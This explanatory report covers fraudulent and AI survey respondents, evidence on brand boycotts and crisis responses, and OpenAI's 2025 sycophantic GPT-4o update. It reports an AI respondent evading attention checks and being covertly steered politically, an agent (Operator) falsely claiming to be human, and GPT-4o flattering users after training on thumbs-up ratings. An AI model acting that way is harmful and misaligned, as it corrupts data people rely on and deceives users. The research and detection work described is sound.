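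A small share of false answers could have produced that revival. If attendance had stayed at 8%, fake respondents making up just over 4% of the sample could have raised the survey's figure to 12% by all claiming to go to church. YouGov also blamed an unusually complex sample and said that fraud tends to matter more in groups that are hard to reach. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that YouGov planned to repeat the survey in 2026 with tighter controls.

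Bogus respondents are hard to remove. In the November 2024 survey, Mercer tested three methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents. The first used trap questions, such as whether the person had visited the International Space Station (10% said they had). The second used a commercial service that checks people before the survey starts. The third kept only people whose names and addresses matched a national voter file.

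| Method | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average effect of answer order | Harris's lead over Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points | 0 |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Commercial checks | 48% | 2% | 4 points | 6 points |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | 9 points | 7 points |

Matching names to the voter file made the data worse. About half the respondents refused to give contact details, and most of those who refused were genuine. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone other than themselves.

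The last column shows why a screening method should not be judged by how close its result is to the actual vote. Trump won by 50% to 48%, and the unscreened data came closest to that by luck. The sample contained too many Harris supporters, and this was offset by bogus respondents, who tended to say they had voted for Trump. In Pew's earlier surveys about the 2020 election, respondents who said yes to nearly everything leaned heavily towards Biden. Mercer suggests that many such respondents name whoever won.

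### Westwood's AI respondent

Careless survey respondents leave traces, such as saying yes to everything, but an AI respondent can avoid leaving them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), Dartmouth College political scientist Sean Westwood describes a program that took surveys in the character of an invented person. He gave it 20 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots, and ran each check 300 times, with a new character each time. The program made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

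The program's answers were also consistent with each other. Characters over 65 reported having children but spending no time at children's sports events, because the program inferred that the children had grown up. When Westwood told it to favour the Republicans, the share of its answers backing a Republican for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%. The characters' stated party membership hardly changed, so a pollster who checked the balance of Democrats and Republicans in the sample would not have noticed the manipulation.

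He then calculated how many such answers would have changed the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have put the other candidate ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have moved the new lead outside the margin of error. The second range looks a little low. It is 45 answers above the first, or 2.8% of an average sample, which is close to the margin of error for one candidate's share. The margin for the gap between two candidates is nearly twice as wide, so clearing it would take more like 90 to 130 fake answers, which is still a small number.

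These figures are calculated, and a close election is the easiest result to flip. If 60% of passengers opposed the ticket office closures in a poll of 1,600, an attacker would need more than 320 fake answers to produce a majority in favour. Westwood also wrote that an attacker would need accounts on the panel that the panel then selects, and that samples drawn from home addresses are probably immune.

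### How common AI respondents are

The main reply, *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), came from five researchers at Microsoft, Prolific (a company that supplies survey respondents) and elsewhere. They distinguish three cases: a person who gets help from a chatbot, an AI agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that keeps an account on a managed panel without being caught. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. Panels such as Prolific's track each member's answers and devices over time, so passing one survey isn't enough for an agent to stay undetected.

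That distinction is correct, and it narrows what Westwood proved. But PNAS rejected the reply, and one of the reply's authors works for Prolific while another used to advise the company. The reply also objects that Westwood withheld his code, which prevents others from checking his results. He has made much the same complaint about Prolific.

Studies have so far found fewer AI respondents than the alarm suggested, though their estimates differ. Martherus, in *Are LLMs Taking Online Surveys?*, estimated in 2025 that about 0.01% of the polling company Morning Consult's interviews in one month showed signs of Operator, an early OpenAI agent. That figure excludes all other agents. In April 2026, a team led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific reported on 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. The team estimated that agents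 made up 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. Even the agents it detected looked more like old-fashioned bots than AI agents. Differences in how carefully real people answered mattered several times more to data quality.

Prolific paid for that study and built the detector it used. In tests, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and passed all 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Even with no mistakes on 124 human surveys, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2% or 3%, so the "1% or less" may consist entirely of false positives. Westwood, who had declined to join the project, pointed out that outsiders can't test the detector.

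The best evidence so far is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026). In it, university researchers first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed and AI agents often failed, then ran the survey on seven platforms.

| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one test | After subtracting false positives |
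|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% | 0% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint | 76 | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% | 18% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% | 40% |

The last column uses the same correction as for bot detectors and assumes that the tests catch every agent. It is probably too high in most rows, because a real person at home who looks up an answer or pastes in text can fail too, and nobody did that with a researcher watching. The samples are also small. Cint's 11.8% is nine people, and Prolific's rate doesn't differ reliably from that of the people tested in person. But the ranking is informative, since a company buying a quick poll can choose where its respondents come from. (Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers at the end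 of July 2026.)

Zhang and colleagues doubt that many better agents went undetected. Six independent experts who hadn't seen the survey built agents for it, and the tests caught all of them. One expert who knew every test built an agent that passed the ones it attempted, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. No one would run it for the reward, but someone who wanted to flip a close poll might, because 52 answers would cost $324. Getting the questionnaire in advance and having 52 accounts selected would be harder than paying for the answers.

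Far more people use AI to help with their own answers. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34% said they had done so on open-ended questions. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 73% said they didn't use it and the rest said they used it for small language corrections. Participants' behaviour suggests more use than that. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though some may have been using a translator. AI help matters little when a survey asks whether someone supports a closure, but it matters a good deal if the company plans to quote passengers' reasons.

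### What panel companies do about it

Panel companies have responded with several layers of checks, including verifying identity when someone joins and comparing a member's answers over time. Prolific has added the detector from its own study, and *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that it was 100% accurate in internal tests. Verasight, which also sells survey samples, called the threat solvable in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025). In the university researchers' later test, Verasight's rate was 8.6%, which was lower than most but higher than the rate among people tested in person.

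*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that instructing people not to use AI had comparatively little impact, though AI agents often admitted to being AI and declined to answer. But Operator told Morning Consult it was human every time, so pollsters can't rely on agents to identify themselves.

A company that buys an opt-in poll should ask the panel how many surveys a member may take in a day, how it checks that members are real, and how often its checks reject real people. The pollster should use several detection tests and change them from one survey to the next, since only the expert who knew the tests in advance got past them. If money allows, it can also put the same questions to a small probability sample, which SSRS, a survey firm, recommends for finding bad data in a larger opt-in sample.

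### A worked example

The rail company polls a random sample of 1,000 passengers, and 18% object to the closures. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.4 points, so the true figure is probably between 15.6% and 20.4%. This whole range is above the 15% threshold the company had set.

If 5% of the answers were fake and all 50 fakes objected, only 130 of the 180 objections came from real people. The true figure is then 130 out of 950 real respondents, or 13.7%, which is below the threshold and outside the margin of error.

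| How the 50 fakes answered | Share of real respondents who object |
|---|---|
| All objected | 13.7% |
| Half objected | 16.3% |
| None objected | 18.9% |

The second row shows the effect of random clicking, which leaves the decision unchanged. Fake responses that all push one way do much more damage, and 36 of them would be enough to raise a result from just under 15% to 18%. When few people object, fake objections can raise the figure a lot, but fake approval can barely lower it.

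A bigger sample wouldn't reduce the error caused by fakes. With 4,000 respondents and the same 5% of fakes, the margin of error would shrink to 1.2 points but the error from the fakes would not change, much as Meng's identity implies for people who choose to respond. The usual margin of error accounts only for random sampling error. A company that can't rule out fakes should work out how many it would take to change its decision, then compare that with the failure rates for the panel it used. A rate of 5% would be surprising on a probability panel but good for several of the opt-in platforms in the university researchers' study.

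### Openly simulated respondents

Some firms openly sell polls in which every respondent is an AI, a practice pollsters call *silicon sampling*. The seller describes imaginary people to a language model, asks it to answer as each of them, and adds up the answers. This isn't fraud, because the buyer knows the respondents aren't real, but the results may not predict what people think.

The company Aaru claimed in 2024 that its simulated voters predicted elections better than humans, based on one congressional primary. GQR's *AI is coming for polling, too* reports that Aaru's forecast for the presidential election showed most swing states nearly tied but gave Kamala Harris slight leads in four of the seven, enough to win. Trump won all seven. Most ordinary polls had shown similar results, so the simulation was about as accurate as they were. GQR is a polling firm that would lose business to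 simulations, but its comparison is fair.

Simulated respondents have done less well in tests on public attitudes. Pew Research Center's May 2026 Q&A sums up many studies, including its own experiments. The studies found that simulated respondents stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats, and understate how much people disagree. The evidence for the last finding includes a 2025 test in which Morning Consult had Operator take a survey 100 times. Operator named vanilla or chocolate as its favourite ice cream 96% of the time.

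Westwood wasn't trying to make his AI respondent match the public, but his data also allow a comparison on a policy question from an earlier political science experiment. Among human respondents, 22.8% neither favoured nor opposed the policy, while the AI respondent gave that answer 0.7% of the time. A simulation like that would make a partly indifferent public look as if almost everyone had taken a side, which is a bad mistake to make during a controversy.

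Giving the model more information may help. *Simulating Public Opinion*, a 2025 study that compares language models with a standard statistical method, argues that age, sex and similar facts are often not enough to predict someone's opinions, and adds moral views and attitudes to the profiles. But an institution usually has to survey people to learn those things, and a model may have little information about a recent dispute. The rail company might use simulated passengers to find confusing questions before real passengers see them, but not to produce the 18% figure.

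### What a good poll still misses

A percentage doesn't show how much people care. The 18% who object may include passengers who would stop taking the train and others who would complain once and then buy a ticket from the machine. As the Cracker Barrel poll showed, people can prefer an old logo without being angry about the new one. The rail company should ask objectors how strongly they feel and what they have already done about it, such as complaining or travelling less. Past actions are better evidence than promises, and the company can check some of them against its sales.

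An overall average can also hide a small group's objections. If 2% of passengers can't use a ticket machine, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them. If all 20 object, they add two points to the total, and the company could report that 82% of passengers don't object to a change that leaves some people unable to travel. Twenty people are also too few to study separately, because the margin of error would be about 22 points. The company could interview another 300 passengers who can't use the machines, perhaps through its assistance service, and report their answers separately, while counting the group as 2% of the overall figure. Whether it's acceptable to shut out a few passengers is partly a legal question, and no threshold for all passengers can settle it.

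Some people have no opinion until the interviewer calls, but often give one anyway, out of politeness or because the question makes the subject sound important. The poll's wording determines how many of these new opinions it collects.

The company can measure this by first asking everyone, without hints, what they have heard about the company recently, if anything. It mentions the ticket offices only after that question. It then asks a random half of the sample whether they had noticed the plan and, if so, what they think of it. The other half reads two neutral sentences describing the plan and the reasons for it, then says whether they support or oppose it.

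Suppose each half has 1,000 people. In the first, 30% had noticed the plan and two-fifths of those object, which makes 12% of all passengers. In the second, 35% object after reading the description. The gap is 23 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6, so chance can't explain it. The 12% measures the current backlash, while the 35% is a rough guide to how many might object if every passenger heard about the closures. It is rough because people would hear about them from angry friends and news reports as well as from two careful sentences. A company that quotes 35% as the current backlash is counting anger that its own survey may have created. But if it quotes only the 12%, it could be unprepared for more objections when the first office shuts.

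### Publishing the method

People can invent whole polls as well as individual respondents. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Neal Rothschild, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a little-known polling firm admitted to faking results in two prominent US election races and called it a "short-term social experiment". In October another firm, Wedgewood Polls, made a similar admission. It had been publishing since June, and its numbers had appeared in polling averages run by The New York Times and others. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that Wedgewood said it wanted to expose the industry's "vulnerabilities".

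The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne caught Wedgewood by looking at its raw data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the firm handed over the files on 15 October and confessed on 20 October, after FiftyPlusOne asked it to comment on what they showed. One aggregator then removed 17 Wedgewood polls. By then, AI services had repeated the firm's figures in answers about 15 races.

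An institution that cites a poll to defend a decision should expect its critics to suspect something similar. It should publish who paid for the poll, who did the fieldwork and when, which population the poll covers, how the pollster recruited people and how many answered. It should also publish every question in the order people saw it, the weighting, the results with and without the respondents the pollster removed as suspect, and the threshold, with the date the institution set it. As with server logs, an independent auditor can examine any raw answers that might identify people.

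## What crisis research shows about losses and responses

A poll can show that 12% of a rail company's passengers object to closing ticket offices, but not how many of them will stop travelling or whether an apology would keep them. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly for consumer brands. The evidence on losses is better because card records and shopping data show what people did, while most tests of apologies and denials measure what people say they think or intend to do.

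### Firestorms and brand reputation

Marketing researchers call a sudden wave of angry posts a *firestorm*. For *Brand crises in the digital age*, Hansen, Kupfer and Hennig-Thurau (2018) searched German tweets from 2012 to 2014 for the names of 700 major brands alongside "shitstorm", the common German word for these events. They counted events that drew at least ten tweets in one day and found 78. The typical firestorm consisted of about 370 tweets over ten days, far fewer than the two million posts about Cracker Barrel.

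YouGov asks Germans every day what they think of various brands, and it had data for 60 of the 78 cases. Hansen and colleagues fitted a trend to each brand's scores over the previous year, used it to forecast later scores, and compared the forecasts with the actual scores. In the week after the firestorm began, 58% of the brands scored below forecast, by 3.4% on average. Two years later, 40% scored below forecast, by 6.9% on average.

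These figures are weaker evidence of harm than they look. Forecasts miss in both directions, so if any shortfall counted as a decrease, about half the brands should have shown one even if firestorms had no effect. The 58% is 35 of 60 brands, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in eight. The 40% is below the half expected by chance. The average declines also leave out every brand that did better than forecast.

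The differences between firestorms are more convincing. Brands that attracted more hostile tweets lost more, both in the first week and two years later. So did brands accused of selling a faulty product or giving poor service, compared with brands that had only said something clumsy or offensive. The short-term drop was larger when the first tweet included a picture or video, but the lasting drop was not. The number of news articles made no detectable difference. Tweet volume was therefore some guide to harm in 2012 to 2014, before AI made it so easy to fake.

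Most people also forgot the firestorms. Hansen and colleagues showed brand logos to 997 people one to four years after the events. About 24% remembered a firestorm involving the brand, and 10% picked the right reason for it. The respondents were 25 on average and two-thirds were women, so the figures may not hold for other customers.

### From opinions to spending

A brand's reputation can fall while its sales rise. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) studied 116 cases of US companies taking controversial stances on social issues such as racial justice or reproductive rights, using a payment card company's records that cover about 20% of American consumer spending. They estimated what each firm would have sold without the stance by combining other firms' sales with the firm's own sales history, weighted to match its sales over the previous two years as closely as possible.

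Revenue rose by about 3% in the first month for a stance that a quarter of consumers had heard about, but very few stances became that well known. In later months, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. But Conway and Boxell also cite an earlier study by Klostermann and colleagues, which found that opinions of firms fell on average after controversial stances. That study used the same YouGov index as Hansen and colleagues. The results likely differ from Conway and Boxell's because the two studies covered different events and because a survey counts people who would never have bought from the firm anyway.

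The 3% average combines two opposite reactions. Conway and Boxell inferred people's views from their donations to political and charitable groups. Donors who agreed with a stance spent 19% more at the firm in the first month, and donors who disagreed spent 12% less. Both effects shrank but were still detectable a year later. People who hadn't donated reacted in the same directions, but less strongly.

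A firm can use these figures to see why its own customers matter more than the public. Suppose that every customer feels as strongly as the donors did. If people who agree with the stance provide 80% of revenue, revenue rises by 12.8% (0.8 × 19% − 0.2 × 12%). If they provide only 20%, it falls by 5.8% (0.2 × 19% − 0.8 × 12%). The firm breaks even when they provide about 39%. Most customers are not donors, so real gains and losses would usually be smaller.

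The companies in the study tended to take stances their customers already liked, so the average gain is a poor forecast for a firm that offends its customers by accident. It is no guide to a backlash over a price rise or a broken product, because hardly anyone buys more to show support for those.

### Goya

In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House, and prominent Latinos called for a boycott. Trump's supporters responded with a *buycott*, a campaign to buy more of the company's products. More than 1,500 news stories had Goya in the headline, but only 18 of them mentioned the buycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023). A reader who relied on this coverage would have expected Goya's sales to collapse.

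Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, examined the shopping records of 33,486 households that had bought Goya products in 2019 or 2020. When Goya faced both a boycott and a "buycott", in which supporters deliberately bought its products, its sales rose by 22%. The increase was 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, and it disappeared within three weeks. Latino households, the company's core customers, did not significantly reduce their purchases. SciTechDaily reports that in heavily Democratic counties a modest boycott effect outlasted the buycott, continuing for up to eight weeks.

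Tuchman attributes the imbalance to how few people could boycott Goya. Only 7% of American households regularly bought the brand, while any shopper could buy a can of its beans to annoy the boycotters.

Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in *Comment on "Frontiers"*, doubt that the buycott explains the whole rise. Unanue made his remarks while announcing a large donation of food to food banks, which may have pleased Latino customers. Trump and his daughter Ivanka also posed with Goya products, which was in effect free advertising. Either could have added enough sales to hide a real boycott. This objection weakens the claim that Latinos ignored the boycott, but Goya's total sales still rose even though the boycott generated 75% more social media chatter than the buycott.

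Bronnenberg and Dubé also question whether sales are the right measure. The activists may have wanted Goya's board to discipline Unanue, and within six months the board voted to censure him. An institution that looked only at revenue would have concluded the campaign had failed.

### Bud Light

In April 2023 Bud Light sent personalised beer cans to Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and conservatives called for a boycott. Good Morning America reported that sales in the week ending 13 May were nearly 25% lower than a year before.

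*The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026) summarises a study in which the economist Aljoscha Janssen followed 585 households that had each bought at least 18 litres of Bud Light in both 2021 and 2022. After the boycott began, they bought 34% to 37% less of it than expected from comparison households, a drop of about 13 cans a month. They replaced roughly half of that with other beer and bought no more wine or spirits. Because these households were regular customers, the loss can't have come from people who posted about Bud Light but never drank it.

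Janssen's data end in December 2023, and the evidence for later years is thinner. *Has Bud Light Recovered?* (2026), from the public relations trade site Everything PR, concludes that the brand has not. It quotes an estimate by the investment firm Evercore ISI that Bud Light will sell 12.7 million barrels in the United States in 2026, down 19.6% from 2024. But that fall came after the first year of the boycott, and the brand's owner, Anheuser-Busch, is moving its marketing money to another of its beers, Michelob Ultra, which would probably reduce Bud Light's sales even if the boycott had no lasting effect.

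Mittal (2023), a business professor, argues that the boycott merely triggered a decline years in the making, and blames a mediocre product and poor management. The company's market share did fall by more than 8% between 2011 and 2021, according to *Cracking Open a Case* (2024). A slow decline can't explain the loss of a quarter of sales within weeks, though it may help explain why so many drinkers never came back.

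### What separates short losses from lasting ones

In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) compared new car registrations in Democratic and Republican counties as Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, became more involved in politics. They estimate that without his partisan activity, Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more cars between October 2022 and April 2025, an increase of 67% to 83%.

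Industry analysts quoted in Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) were sceptical of the estimate, which implies that Tesla would have sold about a million cars a year in the United States. Its best year was around 671,000. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have made that many. The comparison between counties is good evidence that Musk's politics reduced Tesla's sales, but the estimated total also depends on what sales would have been in a county his politics didn't affect, and there may be no such county.

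The retailer Target announced in January 2025 that it would end its diversity programme. Newman (2025) reported that visits to its shops then fell for eight weeks in a row, by an average of 6.2% compared with a year earlier. According to Digiday, Target's chief executive said the company couldn't separate the decision's effect from the effects of weak consumer confidence and possible tariffs. He had a reason to prefer that answer, but these effects are hard to separate.

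| Case | Change | How long it lasted | How easily customers could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goya | Sales up 22% | Less than three weeks | Easily for beans, less so for its adobo seasoning |
| Bud Light | Regular buyers cut purchases by 34% to 37% | At least to the end of 2023 | Very easily |
| Tesla | Sales 40% to 45% below the estimate without Musk's politics | At least to April 2025 | At their next car purchase |
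| Target | Visits down 6.2% on average | At least eight weeks | Easily for most goods |

Jura Liaukonyte, one of the Goya researchers, told MPR News in *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) that the Goya boycott worked best on products with close substitutes. Beer fits that pattern, since drinkers often can't tell brands apart by taste. Tesla fits it too, because sales of other companies' electric and hybrid cars rose by 17% to 22% as buyers switched.

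Losses also depend on whether customers share the objection, but the Goya case shows that a sympathetic customer base isn't enough to cause them. Before the controversy, Goya's customers lived in more Democratic areas than those of any of the other brands in the researchers' 300-brand comparison, yet most of them kept buying. Bud Light lost its regular drinkers and had no buycott to replace them. In NOTUS's *How Bud Light Won Back MAGA*, marketing professor Song Yao said the brand had "sat in the political middle", where any stance would alienate half its customers.

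Visibility may also contribute. Tuchman points out that nobody knows which beans a family buys, whereas a car or a shirt with a logo shows other people what its owner supports. A bottle of beer in a bar does the same. Or the Tesla loss may have lasted simply because Musk kept making political news for years, while Unanue gave one speech.

Four famous cases can't show which of these factors matters most. People study Bud Light because its losses were unusual, so a manager who reads only about it will expect every boycott to be ruinous. Gerald Davis, who studies organisations at the University of Michigan, told Good Morning America that boycotts generally "have very little effect". The 116 events that Conway and Boxell studied are a better guide to the ordinary case, although these were also selected from stances that had caused a spike in news or searches.

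### Matching the response to the blame

The most influential theory of how to respond to a crisis is *situational crisis communication theory*, which the communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs set out in *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis* (2007). It assumes that people judge an organisation by how much they blame it for the crisis. The organisation should first tell people how to protect themselves from any danger and express concern for those affected. It should then accept about as much responsibility as the public attributes to it.

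| How the public sees the organisation | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| As a victim | A false rumour or product tampering | Deny a false rumour; otherwise give information and express concern |
| As the cause of an accident | A technical fault nobody could easily have foreseen | Explain the lack of intent or control |
| As the cause of preventable harm | Selling a product it knew was unsafe | Apologise and compensate |

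An organisation with a bad reputation or a history of similar crises should usually respond as if it were one row further down, because people will blame it more for the same event.

As with the bank's fee for pensioners, it matters whether the accusation is true, not whether bots are spreading it. A company attacked by 10,000 bots may feel like a victim, but customers who hear a true story about an unsafe product will put the company in the bottom row.

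Coombs and Sherry Holladay later introduced the term *paracrisis*, in a 2012 article of that name, for a publicly visible accusation of irresponsible or unethical conduct that could grow into a crisis. The organisation has to deal with the threat in public, even though nothing has stopped working and no product has been recalled. Most of the social media backlashes described so far began as paracrises. The food delivery hoax on Reddit was one for DoorDash and Uber, since millions of people read that the apps were cheating them while customers could still order dinner.

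Tests of the theory support its account of blame more strongly than its advice on how to respond. In *Effects of Attributed Responsibility and Response Strategies on Organizational Reputation* (2016), Ma and Zhan combined the results of many experiments and found that blame was strongly associated with a worse reputation, while choosing the response Coombs recommends had a weaker benefit. A well-chosen statement therefore helps somewhat, but it can't do much for an organisation that people hold responsible for serious harm.

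In a typical experiment of this kind, participants read an invented news story about a company, then its statement, and rate the company a few minutes later. Many of the participants are students or paid online volunteers. They don't regularly buy from the company, see rival products or hear friends argue about the story. Some studies also ask what people would do. For a master's thesis, *Dealing with firestorms*, Jaworski (2019) asked participants about their intention to pass on complaints. People don't always act on such intentions.

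### Silence and early disclosure

Another master's thesis, Neves's *In the Eye of the (Fire)Storm*, found that Facebook users thought worse of a brand that didn't respond after an incident. That is a reason not to ignore people who are already complaining. But experiments on silence usually show every participant the complaint first, so they can't measure the main advantage of silence, which is that fewer people may hear about the complaint.

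Silence is riskier when the organisation knows of a real problem that others are likely to discover. Researchers call disclosing it first "stealing thunder". In a 2005 experiment by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, participants found an organisation more credible when it revealed its own crisis than when someone else did. An-Sofie Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe reported in 2012 that organisations disclosing first could protect their reputations with plain facts, while those that waited needed an apology or something similar. Both studies used invented scenarios in which the bad news reached everyone either way. A company deciding whether to reveal a minor fault has to consider that the fault might otherwise stay unknown, although that does not justify hiding a danger.

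Early disclosure can also protect an institution from fabrication. If a bank has already published who will pay a new fee, customers can check a viral post against the bank's own page. Otherwise, the first detailed account they read may be fake.

### Apologies and false accusations

Halperin, Ho, List and Muir ran a field experiment to measure how different apologies affected spending by 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late (*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, 2022). The most effective apology came with a coupon for a future trip. Some apologies did worse than sending nothing, particularly when Uber apologised repeatedly or promised to do better. A promise raises customers' expectations, so the next late ride annoys them more.

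These customers knew their rides had been late. When the facts are in dispute, an apology can also confirm an accusation that people only half believed. Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks studied this in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), using a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but less when it was dishonesty. One explanation is that people think a person can learn to avoid mistakes, but take a single lie as a sign of bad character.

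Candidates who had denied the accusation did better if later evidence cleared them, and those who had apologised did better if it confirmed their guilt. The experiments on politicians by Schiff and colleagues suggest that a false denial can also help them, at least until someone checks it. An institution that may have to publish its records can't count on a false denial going unchecked, and it would be deceiving the public in any case.

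An institution that doesn't yet know the facts should therefore neither apologise nor issue a denial. It can issue a *holding statement*, a short message in which it states what it knows, what it is checking and when it will report back. A bank facing complaints about a new fee could write, "We have seen reports that the new fee applies to pensioners. We are checking every account type and will publish the answer by 5 p.m." This commits the bank only to the deadline, so it should choose one it can meet.

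If the accusation is false, a correction should give people the fact they need and a way to check it. "Pensioners are exempt, and here is the clause" is more useful than "These claims are misinformation", which relies on people trusting the institution they already suspect.

### Reversing the decision

Reversal is the costliest response, and most of the evidence for it comes from single cases. In principle, it works best when the institution can give back what people lost, for example by cancelling a fee or restoring a product. OpenAI did this when it brought back a model its users missed. Even then, the institution should expect some losses to persist, as Cracker Barrel's did when customer traffic stayed low for months after the old logo returned.

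When people object to a stance, reversing it can add a second group of critics to the first. Some LGBTQ advocates saw Bud Light's initial response as too conciliatory towards the boycotters, and Good Morning America's experts thought the advocates' frustration made the boycott larger. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) links the lack of a buycott, in which supporters buy more to counter a boycott, to the statement by the company's US chief executive. Target's losses began within days of its own reversal.

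Conway and Boxell's figures suggest why. A firm that has taken a stance may have gained 19% from its keenest supporters and lost 12% from its keenest opponents. Withdrawing the stance immediately puts the gain at risk, and opponents may not trust the change enough to return. Nobody can test whether firmly supporting Mulvaney in 2023 would have cost Bud Light's owner less.

### Telling the public about bots

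None of the experiments described here tested whether a company can calm real customers by announcing that bots joined in the criticism, when it can prove they did. Coombs's theory suggests that the announcement could reduce blame only if the accusation against the company is false, and even then it may insult the real people who complained.

The company could test the announcement before making it. It could pick 800 customers at random from those who have heard about the controversy, show half a statement that answers the complaint, and show the other half the same statement with an added sentence about bots. It would then ask how much they blame the company and whether they feel it has listened. With 400 people in each group, the test would detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations about four times in five. The company could also compare the two groups' spending over the following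 months, which would provide the behavioural evidence that most published experiments lack.

### How fast to reply

Public relations advice usually favours speed, and Bud Light has become a standard warning against delay. *From Boycott to Cancel Culture*, a crisis communication paper, treats the company's late response as one of the factors that shaped the boycott. A fast reply can stop a false story before it spreads, but it can also introduce the story to customers who would otherwise never have heard it.

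Suppose a company has a million customers, and a false complaint about it is spreading. One in ten people who see the complaint believe it, but only one in 100 do if they also see the company's explanation. A reply under the original posts reaches half of those who saw the complaint. An email reaches 60% of all customers, and one in 100 of its readers, including people who had never heard of the complaint, then believes it.

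| Customers who have seen the complaint | Believers if the company says nothing | Believers after a reply under the posts | Believers after an email to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 6,800 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,500 | 10,000 |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 27,500 | 26,000 |

Emailing every customer more than triples the number who believe the complaint when few have seen it, but nearly halves that number when half have already seen it. A reply under the posts helps in every row, because it reaches only people who have already seen the complaint. But on some platforms replying pushes a post into more people's feeds, so staff should check how the platform treats replies before posting dozens.

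The tone of a reply should also suit the complaint. In *How to Extinguish an Online Brand Firestorm*, Herhausen, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) advise companies to adapt their replies to the intensity of emotion in the complaint. A customer furious about a lost wedding dress shouldn't receive the same reply as one mildly disappointed by a late parcel.

To use a calculation like this, a company needs to know how many real customers have seen the complaint. View counts and reposts may include bots, so calls to the service desk or a survey of a random sample of customers are better guides. The company also has to allow for growth. If the number of customers who have seen the complaint doubles every three hours, it will rise from 20,000 to 100,000 in about seven hours. Staff can use that time to check the facts and draft the email while they reply under the posts. If the complaint concerns a danger,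 such as a heater that may catch fire, the company should warn every affected customer immediately, however few of them have heard about it.

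## How AI developers have read user reaction

Most of the companies in the crisis research had to wait for sales figures to learn what their customers would do. OpenAI can find out sooner, because ChatGPT users can rate each answer and paying customers can choose between models. It still misjudged its users twice in 2025, first by relying too heavily on their ratings and then by removing a model that some of them loved.

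### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of being honest or useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them on things like accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

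Suppose someone shows the model a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66, but at 40% the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer scores higher whenever ratings make up more than one-third of the total, and a developer could pass that point without anyone deciding that the model should flatter people.

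User ratings can mislead even when they are genuine and every user gives one. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer when they read it, not that the answer did them any good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and none of the pre-release tests measured it. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was poor grounds for overruling the testers because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up data, so it would tend to favour a flattering model for the same reason.

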